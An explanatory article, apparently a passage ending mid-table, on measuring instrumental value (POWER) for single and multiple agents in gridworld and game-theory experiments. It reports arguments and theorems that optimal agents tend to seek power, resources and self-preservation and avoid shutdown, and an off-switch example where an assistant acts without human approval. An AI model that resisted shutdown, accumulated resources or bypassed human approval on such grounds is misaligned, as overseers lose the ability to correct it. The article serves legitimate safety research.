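# When the instrumental goals of several agents align or conflict: theory and reinforcement-learning experiments

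## What are terminal and instrumental goals, and how can instrumental value be measured?

Philosophers and computer scientists use "agent" broadly to mean anything that acts to bring about some outcomes in preference to others, such as a person, a firm or a chess program. An agent pursues its terminal goals for their own sake and its instrumental goals because they help it reach the terminal ones. Agents that share a world can have the same terminal goals but different instrumental goals, or the reverse. Since the late 2000s, AI safety researchers have studied the connection between terminal and instrumental goals, at first with informal arguments and later with theorems and small simulated worlds.

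A warehouse worker takes an extra shift on Saturdays to pay for a flight to see her grandson. She wants the visit for its own sake, but she wants the shift and the money only because they make the visit possible. If her grandson moved in next door, she would no longer need the extra shift. A colleague takes extra shifts to save for a piano. Their ultimate goals are unrelated, yet both want money. An observer who knew nothing about either of them could have guessed that they would, since money helps with so many different goals.

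### The instrumental convergence thesis

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made that kind of guess about machines in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), which argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain "drives", meaning tendencies that are present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. These include improving and protecting themselves, keeping their current goals from being changed, and acquiring resources. His stock example is a robot that aims to play good chess. It can't play once somebody turns it off, so it should try to stay on, even if nobody programmed it to fear death (*The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, 2016). Such systems would also seek resources, because space, time, matter and free energy help with almost any goal. Omohundro added in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) that a system pursuing resources has no particular reason from the outset to care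 whom it hurts.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its name, the instrumental convergence thesis, and its standard wording in *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012). The thesis is that some things, if attained, would raise an agent's chance of reaching its goal for a wide range of final goals (his term for terminal goals) and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He discusses five: self-preservation, keeping one's final goals intact, better reasoning, better technology, and resources. Bostrom disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. Nobody has a drive to file a tax return, for example, but most people file one, which avoids trouble that would interfere with nearly everything else they want.

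The thesis combines a claim about what is useful to agents with a claim about how they behave. The second claim also requires that agents notice what is useful, so Bostrom assumes they are highly intelligent. He allows for many exceptions. A program that can copy itself freely may care little whether any one copy survives, and an agent with good advisers may need little knowledge of its own. Even an agent with a modest goal could keep acquiring resources. If it wants exactly 32 paperclips, it could use more resources to recount them again and again after making them, as long as this didn't require giving up anything it valued more.

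The argument so far is based on examples. To test it, or even to say how useful a given situation is, we need a way to quantify instrumental value.

### States, rewards and policies

The number comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that studies agents acting step by step in pursuit of reward. Its basic model is the Markov decision process. At each step the world is in some *state*, the agent picks an *action*, and the two together determine the next state or the probability of each possible next state. The tutorial *MDPs and the Bellman equation intuitively explained* uses the example of a taxi driver who works between three towns. The state is the town the driver is in, and the action is the choice of the next trip. The driver sometimes has to pass up the best fare to reach a town where later fares are better.

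A *reward function* R represents the agent's terminal goal by giving each state s a number, R(s), for how good that state is for the agent. A *policy* is a rule for which action to take in each state. The *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. A reward t steps away is multiplied by γ^t. With γ = 0.01, a reward two steps away counts for one ten-thousandth of its value, so the agent gives almost no weight to rewards beyond its next move. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for more than a third of its value.

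The *value* of a state under a policy is the discounted total of the rewards the agent can expect if it starts there and follows that policy:

R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …

The *optimal value*, V\*(s), is the highest total that any policy can achieve from that state.

### POWER

Optimal value measures how good a state is for one particular goal. Instrumental value ought to measure how good it is for goals in general, and the obvious move is to average. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, did so, starting from the view in philosophy that power is the ability to achieve a range of goals. They call the result POWER, in capitals to keep it apart from the everyday word:

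POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average over reward functions R of [V\*(s, γ) − R(s)]

The formula averages over a distribution of reward functions, which represent goals the agent might have. For each goal, it uses the optimal value, which is the value of the best possible policy for that goal. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the agent's current state. The agent receives that reward whatever it does next, so the reward doesn't reflect control over the future.

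The factor (1 − γ)/γ turns the discounted total, excluding the first reward, into a weighted average of reward per future step. For example, if every state gives a reward of 1, the discounted total is 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ). Subtracting the first reward leaves γ/(1 − γ), and multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ gives 1. The factor also stops POWER from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, so does POWER.

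Edouard Harris, a co-founder of the company Gladstone AI, offers an informal way to think about POWER. Someone who knows that they will have a goal, but not yet which one, would do well to save money, make friends and learn widely, whether they end up as a janitor or as President of the United States. Similarly, a high-POWER state is a good one to be in before learning one's goal.

Analysts compute POWER, but an agent with a settled goal need not try to maximise it. If the best cell on a map is in a remote corner, a far-sighted agent goes there and stays, even if the corner has little POWER. Harris has suggested that agents will typically gain POWER on the way to their goals and then lose it as they get close, though he proposed this as an experiment to run, not as a result. POWER also depends on the distribution of goals it is averaged over. Turner and colleagues note that if the distribution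 puts all the reward on an inescapable dead end, that dead end has the most POWER.

### POWER on a grid

Harris, with help from Simon Suo, published the first experimental measurements of POWER in October 2022. They used gridworlds, which are maps of square cells where an agent can move up, down, left or right, or stay put. Each cell is a state. They repeatedly drew every cell's reward independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, and computed the best policy for each draw by value iteration, which updates the states' estimated values from one another until they stop changing. The agents have a complete map and act optimally without learning from mistakes, so the results are clean but somewhat removed from how practical systems behave.

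On a 3x3 grid, the centre has more POWER than a corner. Every cell is within two steps of the centre, while opposite corners are four steps apart. One can check the ordering by hand for a very short-sighted agent, with γ close to 0. Only the next step counts for this agent, so POWER is the expected reward of the best cell within one step. The expected maximum of n independent uniform draws between 0 and 1 is n/(n + 1).

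| Position on the 3x3 grid | Cells within one step, its own included | POWER with γ near 0 | Average steps to a cell picked at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corner | 3 | 3/4 = 0.75 | 2.00 |
| Middle of an edge | 4 | 4/5 = 0.80 | 1.67 |
| Centre | 5 | 5/6 ≈ 0.83 | 1.33 |

Only the last column matters to a patient agent. It will eventually reach the best cell, so a poor starting position hurts it only through the time it spends on worse cells along the way. On a grid this small, the cell with the most exits is also the closest to the other cells, so short-sighted and far-sighted agents rank the positions the same way.

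Harris measured POWER on a 7x7 maze with dead ends, corridors and junctions. For a short-sighted agent (γ = 0.01), POWER was lowest at dead ends, higher in corridors and highest at junctions, and all junctions scored about the same regardless of location. The arithmetic used for the small grid explains this. A dead end offers two cells for the next step, a corridor three and a three-way junction four, which gives values of roughly 0.67, 0.75 and 0.80. For a far-sighted agent (γ = 0.99), the highest POWER was in a few cells near the middle of the maze. Harris compares two junctions with the same number of exits. One is at least ten steps from the far corner of the maze, while the other is within seven steps of every cell. The short-sighted agent is indifferent between them, but the far-sighted agent prefers the second. Intermediate discount factors gave intermediate patterns, and a larger,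 irregular map of 220 cells showed the same shift from many local peaks to a few central ones as γ increased.

Harris describes this as POWER concentrating as the planning horizon grows, but he is explicit that the comparison is relative, since the colours of each heat map run from that map's lowest value to its highest. In absolute terms, a far-sighted agent has high POWER almost everywhere, because it can reach the best cell from anywhere and enjoy it for a long time. Turner and colleagues proved that when an agent can step back and forth between two states, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the POWER of the two states differs by at most 1 − γ. At γ = 0.99 that is 0.01 per step, so a cell seven steps from the centre can have at most 0.07 less POWER than the centre, about half the gap between a dead end and a junction for the short-sighted agent. Far-sighted agents with different goals thus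 tend to favour the same few cells, but this doesn't show how much any of them would give up to hold one.

Harris also writes that absolute POWER always rises with the discount factor γ. This is true in his grids, where the agent can always stand still, but not in every environment. In one of Turner and colleagues' examples, the agent can stay in its current state or visit a neighbour that sends it straight back, and POWER falls from 2/3 towards 7/12 as γ goes from 0 to 1.

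### What Turner and colleagues proved

Gridworld measurements hold only for the grids measured. Turner and colleagues proved a more general result for a single agent in any Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions and certain symmetries. If the futures available after one action include a copy of those available after another, with different states filling the same roles, then under mild further conditions the first action is optimal for most reward functions and tends to lead to higher POWER. When the agent cares only about its long-run average reward (the limiting case γ = 1), and one set of possible final situations contains such a copy of another, optimal policies tend to end up in the larger set. Shutdown is usually a single final situation with no way out, so avoiding it is optimal for most reward functions. In their Pac-Man example, the rules of the game stay the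 same but an arbitrary reward function replaces the scoring, and the best policy still usually avoids the ghosts.

"Most" has an exact meaning here. Suppose a robot can switch itself off for good, or walk down a hall and settle in any of three rooms. If a reward function gives these four final states four different values, there are 24 ways to assign those values to the states. In six of them, the off state gets the highest value and a patient robot should switch itself off. In the other 18, it should stay on. The theorems compare counts of this kind. They show that, whichever reward function one starts with, at least as many rearrangements of its values favour the choice with more options as favour the other. This result concerns the set of possible goals and does not establish how likely people are to build agents with any particular goal. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers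 usually try to specify a good reward function, but suspect that harmless ones may be hard to find.

The theorems also allow having options and seeking POWER to differ. In one environment that Turner and colleagues constructed, heading for the higher-POWER state is a detour for most reward functions, because POWER is a mean and a few goals with very large payoffs can raise it. The theorems assume perfect decision-makers, but *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* derives similar tendencies for a wide range of procedures, including some that learn from experience, provided that a change of settings can redirect them from one outcome to another. Turner (2022) reports in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* that the tendency also grows stronger as more power is at stake. Philosophers dispute how much of this carries over to real AI systems. Thorstad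 challenges the inference in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, and *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) finds instrumental convergence most predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power.

None of these results involves a second agent. Turner and colleagues conjecture that far-sighted optimal agents would accumulate resources to the detriment of others, but they do not yet understand formally if, when or why this happens. Bostrom warned that the presence of rivals of similar strength complicates the reasons for acquiring resources in ways nobody fully understood. Harris saw a hint of competition between far-sighted agents in his mazes, but declined to draw conclusions from mazes with only one agent. The two warehouse workers can both want money without getting in each other's way until there is only one Saturday shift available. It remains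 an open question whether several agents will fight over the same few states when many different goals make those states valuable.

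## How can instrumental value be measured when agents share a world?

The formula for POWER averages the optimal value of a state, which is the most reward that any policy can earn from there. For a single agent, this value depends only on the environment and the reward function. With a second agent present, it also depends on what that agent does. For example, what a warehouse worker can earn by turning up on Saturday depends on whether her colleague turns up too, and what he can earn depends on whether she does.

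An obvious fix is to assume that the agents play a *Nash equilibrium*, which is a set of strategies, one per player, in which no player could do better by changing only their own strategy. But a game can have several equilibria, and they can be worth very different amounts to the same player.

Suppose Ann and Ben want to spend the evening together but can't contact each other beforehand. Ann prefers boxing and Ben prefers ballet. Each gets a reward of 3 if they meet at their own favourite event, 2 if they meet at the other one, and 0 if they miss each other. Both going to the boxing is an equilibrium, and so is both going to the ballet. In a third equilibrium, each picks their own favourite with probability 3/5, and they miss each other about half the time. Ann's expected reward is 3 if they settle on boxing, 2 if they settle on ballet, and 1.2 if they randomise. The definition of equilibrium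 doesn't determine which of these values counts as the most Ann can achieve, so a version of POWER built on it would have no definite value.

### POWER as the best response

Jacob Stavrianos and Alex Turner (2021), in *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games*, proposed a measure that works whether or not the players are in equilibrium. Turner had first thought of power as the ability to get one's way against everyone else's best efforts, but decided that this wasn't quite right. Colleagues on a joint project, for example, rarely try to sabotage one another or do exactly what one of them wants, and mostly pursue their own partly overlapping aims.

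The chosen measure is how well each player could do by responding to the others, given everyone's strategies. Turner explains it by analogy with the single-agent case. In a one-round game, what the other players are doing makes up a player's situation, just as the current state does for a lone agent.

To allow for many possible goals, Stavrianos and Turner use a *Bayesian game*, which goes as follows. Chance first gives each player a *type*, which determines what that player finds rewarding. The players know how likely each combination of types is, but each sees only their own. They then choose actions at the same time, and each receives a reward that depends on their type and on everybody's actions. A strategy is a rule that gives an action, or a set of probabilities over actions, for each type the player might turn out to have. The POWER of player i is then

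POWER(i, σ) = the average over types tᵢ of [the maximum over actions aᵢ of fᵢ(tᵢ, aᵢ, σ₋ᵢ)]

Here σ is the full list of strategies and σ₋ᵢ is the same list without player i's. The function fᵢ gives player i's expected reward from action aᵢ, averaged over the other players' types and any randomness in their strategies. The maximum replaces the optimal value used for a single agent, and there is no discount factor because there are no later rounds. Player i's own strategy doesn't appear in the formula, so their POWER is the same whether they play well or badly.

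Stavrianos and Turner proved a theorem about *constant-sum games*, in which the players' rewards always add up to the same total, c. In these games, the players' POWER adds up to at least c, and to exactly c only when their strategies form a Nash equilibrium.

The proof is short. For every player i and every type tᵢ,

maximum over aᵢ of fᵢ(tᵢ, aᵢ, σ₋ᵢ) ≥ average of fᵢ(tᵢ, aᵢ, σ₋ᵢ) over the actions that i's strategy selects

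because an average can't exceed the maximum. Averaging both sides over types turns the left side into player i's POWER and the right side into the reward that player i actually expects. Adding up over all players gives

total POWER ≥ total expected reward = c

The two sides are equal only if every player, whatever their type, is choosing a best response to the others, which is the definition of a Nash equilibrium in a Bayesian game.

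For example, in the game of matching pennies, two players, Even and Odd, each show heads or tails. If the coins match, Even wins 1 and Odd loses 1. Otherwise, Odd wins 1 and Even loses 1, so c = 0. Each player has only one possible goal, so there is nothing to average over.

| How often Even plays heads | How often Odd plays heads | Even's POWER | Odd's POWER | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always | Always | 1 | 1 | 2 |
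| 75% | 75% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 50% | Always | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If both players always play heads, Even could win 1 by carrying on, and Odd could win 1 by switching to tails. Their POWER adds up to 2, although they can't both win. If both toss fair coins, neither can gain anything by changing, and the total falls to 0. A player's POWER depends only on how the opponent plays. In the row where Even tosses a fair coin and Odd always plays heads, Even expects to win nothing but has a POWER of 1, because Odd is predictable. Stavrianos and Turner make the same point with chess. In a game between two beginners, either could win easily by playing optimally, so both have the power to win.

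In a discussion of the article, the researcher Adam Shimi objected that the result was "pretty obvious", because if one player gets better at a zero-sum game, the others have less room to get what they want. Turner replied that the usefulness of power for most goals had also seemed obvious before anyone proved it, and that he valued having a proof that used the same notion of POWER as the single-agent theorems. He also admitted that he had wrongly expected the players' POWER to add up to a constant under any strategies, and at first didn't believe the theorem. After rereading the article, Shimi suggested that Turner's intuition had treated POWER as a player's prospects of winning, when it is how well the player could do if everything else stayed fixed. Shimi had missed this point on a first reading and came away liking the definition somewhat more.

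Daniel Kokotajlo raised a different worry, that total POWER goes up when everyone plays worse. He suggested measuring "useful power", meaning a player's share of the total, so that general incompetence wouldn't look like general empowerment. Turner thought this would hide a real effect, since bad play does create opportunities for others. They didn't resolve the disagreement, but the table can be read in a way that fits both views. Each player's POWER is what that player could get if the other kept the same strategy, so it is misleading to add these amounts as if the players could collect them all at once.

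The theorem covers only constant-sum games, where the players' goals are directly opposed. Stavrianos and Turner conjecture that in games with several players more generally, when one player gains POWER, another tends to lose it. They call this power-scarcity. When a reader asked whether it holds outside constant-sum games, Stavrianos answered that they had proved only a limiting case, and that he expected the effect to depend on how similar the players' reward functions are. Games with identical rewards are the opposite extreme from constant-sum games. He and Turner suspected that in those games each player would have as much POWER as the best possible behaviour by the others could provide. That can't be true for every set of strategies. If Ann and Ben both preferred boxing but each went to the ballet expecting to find the other there, neither could do better by changing plans alone, and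 both would have less POWER than if they had gone to the boxing.

A general result would matter for AI because, as Stavrianos put it, it would give us reason to expect an AI whose goals are roughly unrelated to human ones to compete with people for power. Testing that requires a measure that applies to unrelated goals and to worlds that unfold over many steps. It also requires deciding which strategies to hold fixed. Shimi noted that the 2021 definition makes POWER depend on what the other players will actually do, which is itself hard to work out.

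### A human who plans first and an AI that adapts

Harris and Suo (2022), in *Instrumental convergence*, decide whose strategy to hold fixed by assuming that one agent learns much faster than the other. They call the slower one Agent H, for human, and the faster one Agent A, for AI. People learn far faster than evolution, so the natural world seems fixed to H. Likewise, H seems fixed to A, because a powerful AI would learn far faster than people.

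Both agents live on a gridworld and move at the same time. A joint state records where each of them is, so a 3x3 grid has 9 × 9 = 81 joint states. A reward function gives a number between 0 and 1 to every joint state, not just to every cell. The reward H gets for standing in the centre therefore changes when A moves, even if the agents can pass straight through each other. The procedure has five steps:

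1. Draw a pair of reward functions, one for H and one for A, from a joint distribution. The distribution determines how closely the two agents' goals tend to match.
2. Let A move at random, choosing each available action with equal probability, and compute the best policy for H in that world. Harris and Suo call A's random behaviour its *seed policy*. It represents a time before anyone has built the AI, when its parts are just another piece of nature.
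3. Freeze H's policy and compute the best policy for A against it.
4. Let both agents follow these policies, and work out how much reward each can expect from every joint state.
5. Repeat for many pairs of reward functions and average the results.

Writing π_H and π_A for the two policies, R_H and R_A for the reward functions and s for the joint state, the definitions are:

POWER_H(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average of [V_H(s, γ) when H follows π_H and A follows π_A, minus R_H(s)]

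POWER_A(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average of [V_A(s, γ) when A follows π_A and H follows π_H, minus R_A(s)]

V_H and V_A are the expected discounted total rewards for H and A. The formulas average over the pairs of reward functions and the policies that go with them. As with a single agent, they leave out the current state's reward and rescale the rest to a reward per step.

The main text of the original write-up gives a different formula for H's POWER, which mistakenly subtracts A's reward, R_A(s), from H's value instead of H's own reward, R_H(s). The technical appendix has the correct version. The mistake would barely have affected the results, because both agents' rewards are uniform between 0 and 1 and so average 0.5. Subtracting the wrong one gives the same POWER apart from sampling error.

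The example of Ann and Ben, with Ann as H and Ben as A, shows the effect of planning order. If Ben chose at random, Ann would expect 1.5 from the boxing and 1 from the ballet, so she plans to go to the boxing. Ben knows her plan and joins her, so he gets 2 and she gets 3. The procedure has picked one of the three equilibria without anyone having to compare them.

The procedure may not produce an equilibrium. Suppose Ben still wants to meet Ann, but Ann would now rather avoid him. Boxing is worth 3 to her if she goes alone and 1 if Ben is there, while ballet is worth 2 alone and 0 with Ben. If Ben moves randomly, she expects 2 from boxing and 1 from ballet, so she again plans to go to the boxing. Ben follows her, and she gets 1. She would get 2 by switching to the ballet while he stayed at the boxing, but the procedure never lets her switch.

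Harris and Suo describe the agents as "training" and "learning", but they use no neural networks. H can treat A as part of the environment when A moves at random, and A can treat H the same way when H's policy is frozen. Each agent therefore faces an ordinary Markov decision process, in which every state has a single optimal value that value iteration computes directly. The uncertainty comes from averaging over a limited sample of reward functions, not from imperfect learning.

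When Turner reposted Stavrianos's article on his own website, he added a warning against the misconception that reward functions specify goals. He argues that reward acts during training much like a learning rate for each piece of data, shaping a system's behaviour without necessarily becoming its goal. This is a serious problem for conclusions about trained AI systems, but not for the gridworld experiments, where each agent's policy is by construction the best one for its reward function in the world it planned for.

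Gladstone AI has released the code for these experiments as POWERplay, which estimates POWER for one or two agents and can regenerate any figure from the series. The download is about 500 MB because it includes results from earlier runs, which show users what normal output looks like. The company hoped that a graduate student who knows some Python could start reproducing the experiments within an hour and have new results within a week.

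### Comparing goals and comparing POWER

To relate terminal goals to instrumental ones, Harris and Suo use two correlation coefficients, both of which run from −1 to 1.

The *reward correlation*, β, compares terminal goals. For any joint state s, it is the correlation between R_H(s) and R_A(s) across the pairs of reward functions in the distribution:

β = covariance of R_H(s) and R_A(s) / (standard deviation of R_H(s) × standard deviation of R_A(s))

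The rewards for every state come from the same distribution, so β is the same for every state. It equals 1 if H and A always have identical reward functions and 0 if their reward functions are independent. Harris and Suo call β a crude measure of how well the agents' goals match.

The *POWER correlation*, α, measures how the instrumental values of H and A are related. Each joint state has one POWER value for H and one for A, and α is the correlation between these values across all joint states (81 pairs on the 3x3 grid). Joint states that are good for H tend to be good for A if α is positive, and bad for A if it is negative. Identical goals give α = 1, while independent goals gave about −0.5 on the 3x3 grid.

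Harris agreed with a reader's illustration in which a person builds a house with an AI's help. To find β, one would compare how much the person and the AI like each possible arrangement of matter, including the finished houses. To find α, one would compare how well placed each is at every stage of construction, given the various houses they might turn out to want. If both want a swimming pool, a large hole in the back garden puts both in a good position.

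The correlation α measures whether the two agents' POWER values move together, but not how far they move. Suppose H's POWER in three states is 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, while A's is 0.702, 0.701 and 0.700. Then α is −1, the strongest possible disagreement, although A's POWER barely changes. α therefore compares how the agents rank states, while the POWER values themselves show how much either agent would gain or lose. The calculation also gives every joint state equal weight, whether or not the agents would ever reach it.

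### What H is allowed to know

The set-up strongly favours A, which knows H's policy exactly and responds to it perfectly. H plans as if A moved at random, and never revises its plan. Harris accepts that this models a limiting case, not a period in which people and AI systems are still adapting to each other. He also says that it is of little use for understanding two evenly matched chess players, or agents that know only part of what the other is doing.

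This imbalance means that the two POWER values measure somewhat different things. A's POWER is close to what Stavrianos and Turner had in mind, which is how well an agent could do in response to the other agent's fixed behaviour. H's POWER is how well H does if it keeps a policy made for a different world. Harris and Suo acknowledge that this loosens the original definition, which considered only optimal behaviour. If A kept its policy and H could respond, H would do at least as well as its POWER indicates, and possibly much better. A low value for H might therefore mean that the situation is bad for H, or only that H's old policy works badly in it.

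The random seed policy is also a choice, and Harris and Suo report that this choice had a fairly strong effect in early tests. When they gave A a deterministic seed policy instead of a random one, H tended to be easier for A to exploit later. A plausible reason is that H had planned around a single predictable pattern, so its plan suited only that pattern. They published results only for the random seed policy and recommended a systematic study of the alternatives.

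In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig and Potham (2025) propose a more recent measure of human power, which they want to use to design a robot that deliberately increases people's power without knowing their goals. They also compute how people would behave before computing the robot's policy, partly, they say, to avoid the problem of multiple equilibria. But their simulated people expect the robot to take the worst action, from their point of view, that it hasn't promised to avoid, rather than a random one.

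Heitzig and Potham say they chose this assumption because of the incentives it creates, not because it is realistic. If Ben were the robot, Ann's worst case would be a reward of 0 wherever she went, because he might go to the other event. If he promised to go to the boxing, her worst case there would rise to 3. A robot that aims to increase human power therefore has a reason to make such promises, and it can do so without guessing what Ann wants.

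They also allow for habit and imperfect reasoning, whereas H plans perfectly for the world it expects. They measure power differently too. In their model, a goal is an event that a person might want to bring about, and its value is the probability of achieving it. They raise each probability to an exponent ζ, add the results and take the base-2 logarithm. Someone who can choose with certainty between two outcomes has log₂ 2 = 1 bit of power. With ζ = 2, someone who can choose only between two coin tosses, with four possible outcomes between them, has log₂(4 × 1/4) = 0 bits. Plain averaging, as in POWER, does not distinguish a reliable outcome from a gamble with the same expected reward.

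Like Harris and Suo, Heitzig and Potham then evaluate people's behaviour against what the robot actually does, which may differ from what those people expected. Both approaches fix human behaviour in advance to get a definite number for human power, and that number depends on what the modeller assumes people expect from the machine.

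## Do identical terminal goals guarantee identical instrumental goals?

On the 3x3 grid, Harris and Suo first gave Agent H and Agent A the same reward function in every draw, so the reward correlation β was 1. They then computed both agents' POWER in all 81 joint states. The two agents had the same POWER in every state, so the POWER correlation α was also 1.

Like a lone agent, H had the most POWER in the centre and the least in a corner. But it also had more POWER when A was in the centre than at an edge or in a corner, and its POWER was highest when both agents were in the centre. When two agents share a terminal goal, each benefits if the other is well placed to pursue it.

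### Why the match is exact

The match doesn't depend on this particular grid. H and A move at the same time, so they pass through the same sequence of joint states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. If they share a reward function R, they also receive the same reward at every step. Therefore

V_H(s) = the average of [R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …] = V_A(s)

The average here covers any randomness in the world or in the agents' policies. The steps that turn value into POWER are the same for both agents, so POWER_H(s) = POWER_A(s) in every state s. The two agents' POWER values therefore have a correlation of α = 1, as long as POWER isn't the same in every state.

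The proof doesn't require either policy to be good. H and A could both act at random and would still agree about every state. They also agree for each reward function separately, before any averaging. But they need the same discount factor. Suppose one route gives a reward of 1 at the next step and nothing afterwards, and another gives nothing at the next step and 1 at every step after that. With γ = 0.1, the first route is worth 0.1 and the second about 0.01. With γ = 0.9, they are worth 0.9 and 8.1. An agent with γ = 0.1 would therefore choose the first route and an agent with γ = 0.9 the second, although both assign the same reward to every state.

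More surprisingly, H was slightly better off when A had the freedom of movement than when H had it. H's POWER was 0.9206 with A in the centre and H in a corner, and 0.9139 with the positions reversed.

If the two agents had planned as a team, the swap would have made no difference on average, because Harris and Suo drew the reward for every joint state independently from the same distribution. Sampling error aside, the gap must come from the order of planning. Only A planned for its partner's real behaviour, so it probably makes better use of extra options. Harris describes this in terms of trust, saying that A can look after H's interests better than H can. But the difference is less than 1%, and it depends on A being perfectly competent and perfectly loyal.

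### The same goal or the same words?

Two people who both want to win a race have the same goal in one sense, but only one can win. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a survey of how systems of several AI agents can fail, calls such goals symmetric and distinguishes them from identical goals. Agents with identical goals rank all outcomes in the same order, like teammates who win a prize together or not at all.

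In the grid, H and A could both describe their goal as "I want to stand in the centre" and still have different reward functions. Each agent's reward function gives 1 to every joint state in which that agent is in the centre. When H is in the centre and A is in a corner, H gets 1 and A gets 0, so the proof doesn't apply to these reward functions.

Whether the agents compete depends on the world. In Harris and Suo's first experiments, the agents could share a cell, so both could stand in the centre and achieve their goals. If each cell has room for only one agent, they have to compete for the centre or take turns. Suppose cells can't be shared and both agents want the same cell, picked at random from the nine. In any joint state, H is on that cell with probability 1/9, A is on it with probability 1/9, and they are never both on it. The covariance of their rewards is 0 − 1/81 and each variance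 is 8/81, so β = −1/8. By this measure, the agents' goals are slightly opposed even though they are described in the same words.

People rarely have identical goals in the strict sense. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* gives the example of a sports team whose members want to win the match but may also care who scores the deciding point. Designers can more easily give several AI systems exactly the same goal, for example by using the team's total reward as each system's reward, as in some experiments with the resource-sharing game Commons Harvest. Running several copies of one program doesn't guarantee that they share a goal. If each copy's goal is to maximise its own score, or to keep itself running, their goals are symmetric rather than identical, and the copies may well compete.

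### Partners who know different things

A reader of the original write-up imagined two agents who want exactly the same house but can't see each other's internal workings. Each might worry that the house would be built wrong in its absence. It would then protect itself, collect resources to do so, and perhaps fight the other agent over them. Harris replied that we can learn little about this case from the model, because neither H nor A ever has to guess what the other is doing or intends.

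Private information can make a team disagree about what to do next. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, describes two rescuers looking for a victim who is equally likely to be behind the left or the right door. Each rescuer gets a private signal that is correct 80% of the time and must choose a door without consulting the other. They share a score of 10 if both choose the victim's door, −10 if both choose the empty one, and a penalty if they choose different doors.

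In 32% of cases, one rescuer gets a left signal and the other a right signal. The first rescuer values a plan for both to go left at 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6. The second values the same plan at −6. They want the same thing but rank the two doors in opposite ways. Someone who saw both signals would value either door at 0, so the rescuers disagree only about the facts and could resolve this by sharing their signals.

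If the rescuers can't talk, their best plan depends on the penalty for splitting up. Garrido-Merchán calculates that with a penalty of 2, each should follow their own signal, for an average score of 5.36. A planner who saw both signals could average 6. With a penalty of 20, following the signals averages −0.4, so the rescuers do better to ignore their signals and always enter the same door, which averages 0.

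Neither rescuer has any reason to resist the other. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) shows that even when a human and an AI assistant receive exactly the same payoff, the best joint plan sometimes has the assistant act without giving the human a chance to switch it off.

In their example, the human wants to delete some files. The human knows which version of the operating system is running, and the assistant knows whether the code for deleting them is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely. Running the code gives both of them the payoff below, and not running it gives 0.

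| Operating system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

The assistant can run the code at once, wait for the human to approve or block it, or give up. If it always waits, the human should approve on version 2.0 and block on version 1.0, for an average payoff of 1. The average rises to 7/4 if the assistant runs legacy code at once and waits only when the code is modern. The two plans give the same results on version 2.0. On version 1.0, a human who is always asked has to block everything, because a crash would lose more than a success would gain. Under the second plan, the legacy code runs successfully without approval, and the human blocks only the modern code.

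So the assistant has an instrumental reason to bypass its off switch, and the human has the same reason to want it bypassed. Garber and colleagues also prove that the assistant can always defer without loss if the human knows everything the assistant knows, or if the assistant can tell the human everything it has seen. Smaller improvements in the human's information can have the opposite effect on deference. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, showing the human the full version number instead of just its first digit raises the best average payoff from 1 to 4/3, but the assistant then waits for approval less often. If the human draws no conclusions from the assistant's behaviour, which resembles H's position in the gridworld, giving the human extra information can even lower the shared payoff.

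These games last one round, and asking the human carries no penalty. Garber and colleagues don't establish how often such cases arise in practice. Their examples also don't include a struggle over resources. The two housebuilders would have such a struggle only if they doubted each other's goal or ability. If each knew that the other wanted the same house and was equally able to build it, each would have as much reason to protect the other as to protect itself.

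### Partners who might fail

Such doubts can be reasonable, since a partner may break down, come under somebody else's control or acquire different incentives. Li and Dennis (2023), in *The Benefits of Power Regularization in Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, train agents to allow for this. They measure one agent's power over another by the damage it could do in a single step. This is different from POWER, so it helps to call it *adversarial power*:

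adversarial power of j over i = i's expected total reward if everyone follows their policies, minus i's expected total reward if j makes the move that is worst for i and then returns to its policy

Each agent maximises its task reward minus λ times its partner's adversarial power over it, summed over all steps. One can think of λ as roughly the chance, at each step, that the partner makes the move that harms the agent most. In Li and Dennis's one-step example game, a player can choose a safe move worth 2 or a risky move worth 3, which the other player can reduce to 0. The risky move scores 3 − 3λ, so the safe move is better when λ is above 1/3.

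They then tested the idea on two agents with a shared reward in a version of Overcooked, a cooking game on a grid. One cook can reach only onions and the other only tomatoes, and each soup needs three of the same vegetable. A shared pot sits between the cooks, and each has a private pot further away. They can make nine soups in the time allowed if one uses the shared pot and the other a private one, but only eight if both use their private pots. Trying for the ninth soup is risky, because the cook who walks past the shared pot could drop in the wrong vegetable, and nobody can take it out.

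In a second version, the cooks handle chemicals, and a wrong mixture causes an explosion with a penalty of 100,000. Li and Dennis set λ to 0.25 in the kitchen and 0.0001 in the laboratory. The table gives averages over five training runs.

| Setting | What the agents maximised | Task reward | Adversarial power over agent 0 | Adversarial power over agent 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | Task reward only | 104.9 | 217 | 204 |
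| Kitchen | Task reward minus penalty | 94.4 | 86 | 77 |
| Laboratory | Task reward only | 104.7 | 139,950 | 242,364 |
| Laboratory | Task reward minus penalty | 94.2 | 138 | 132 |

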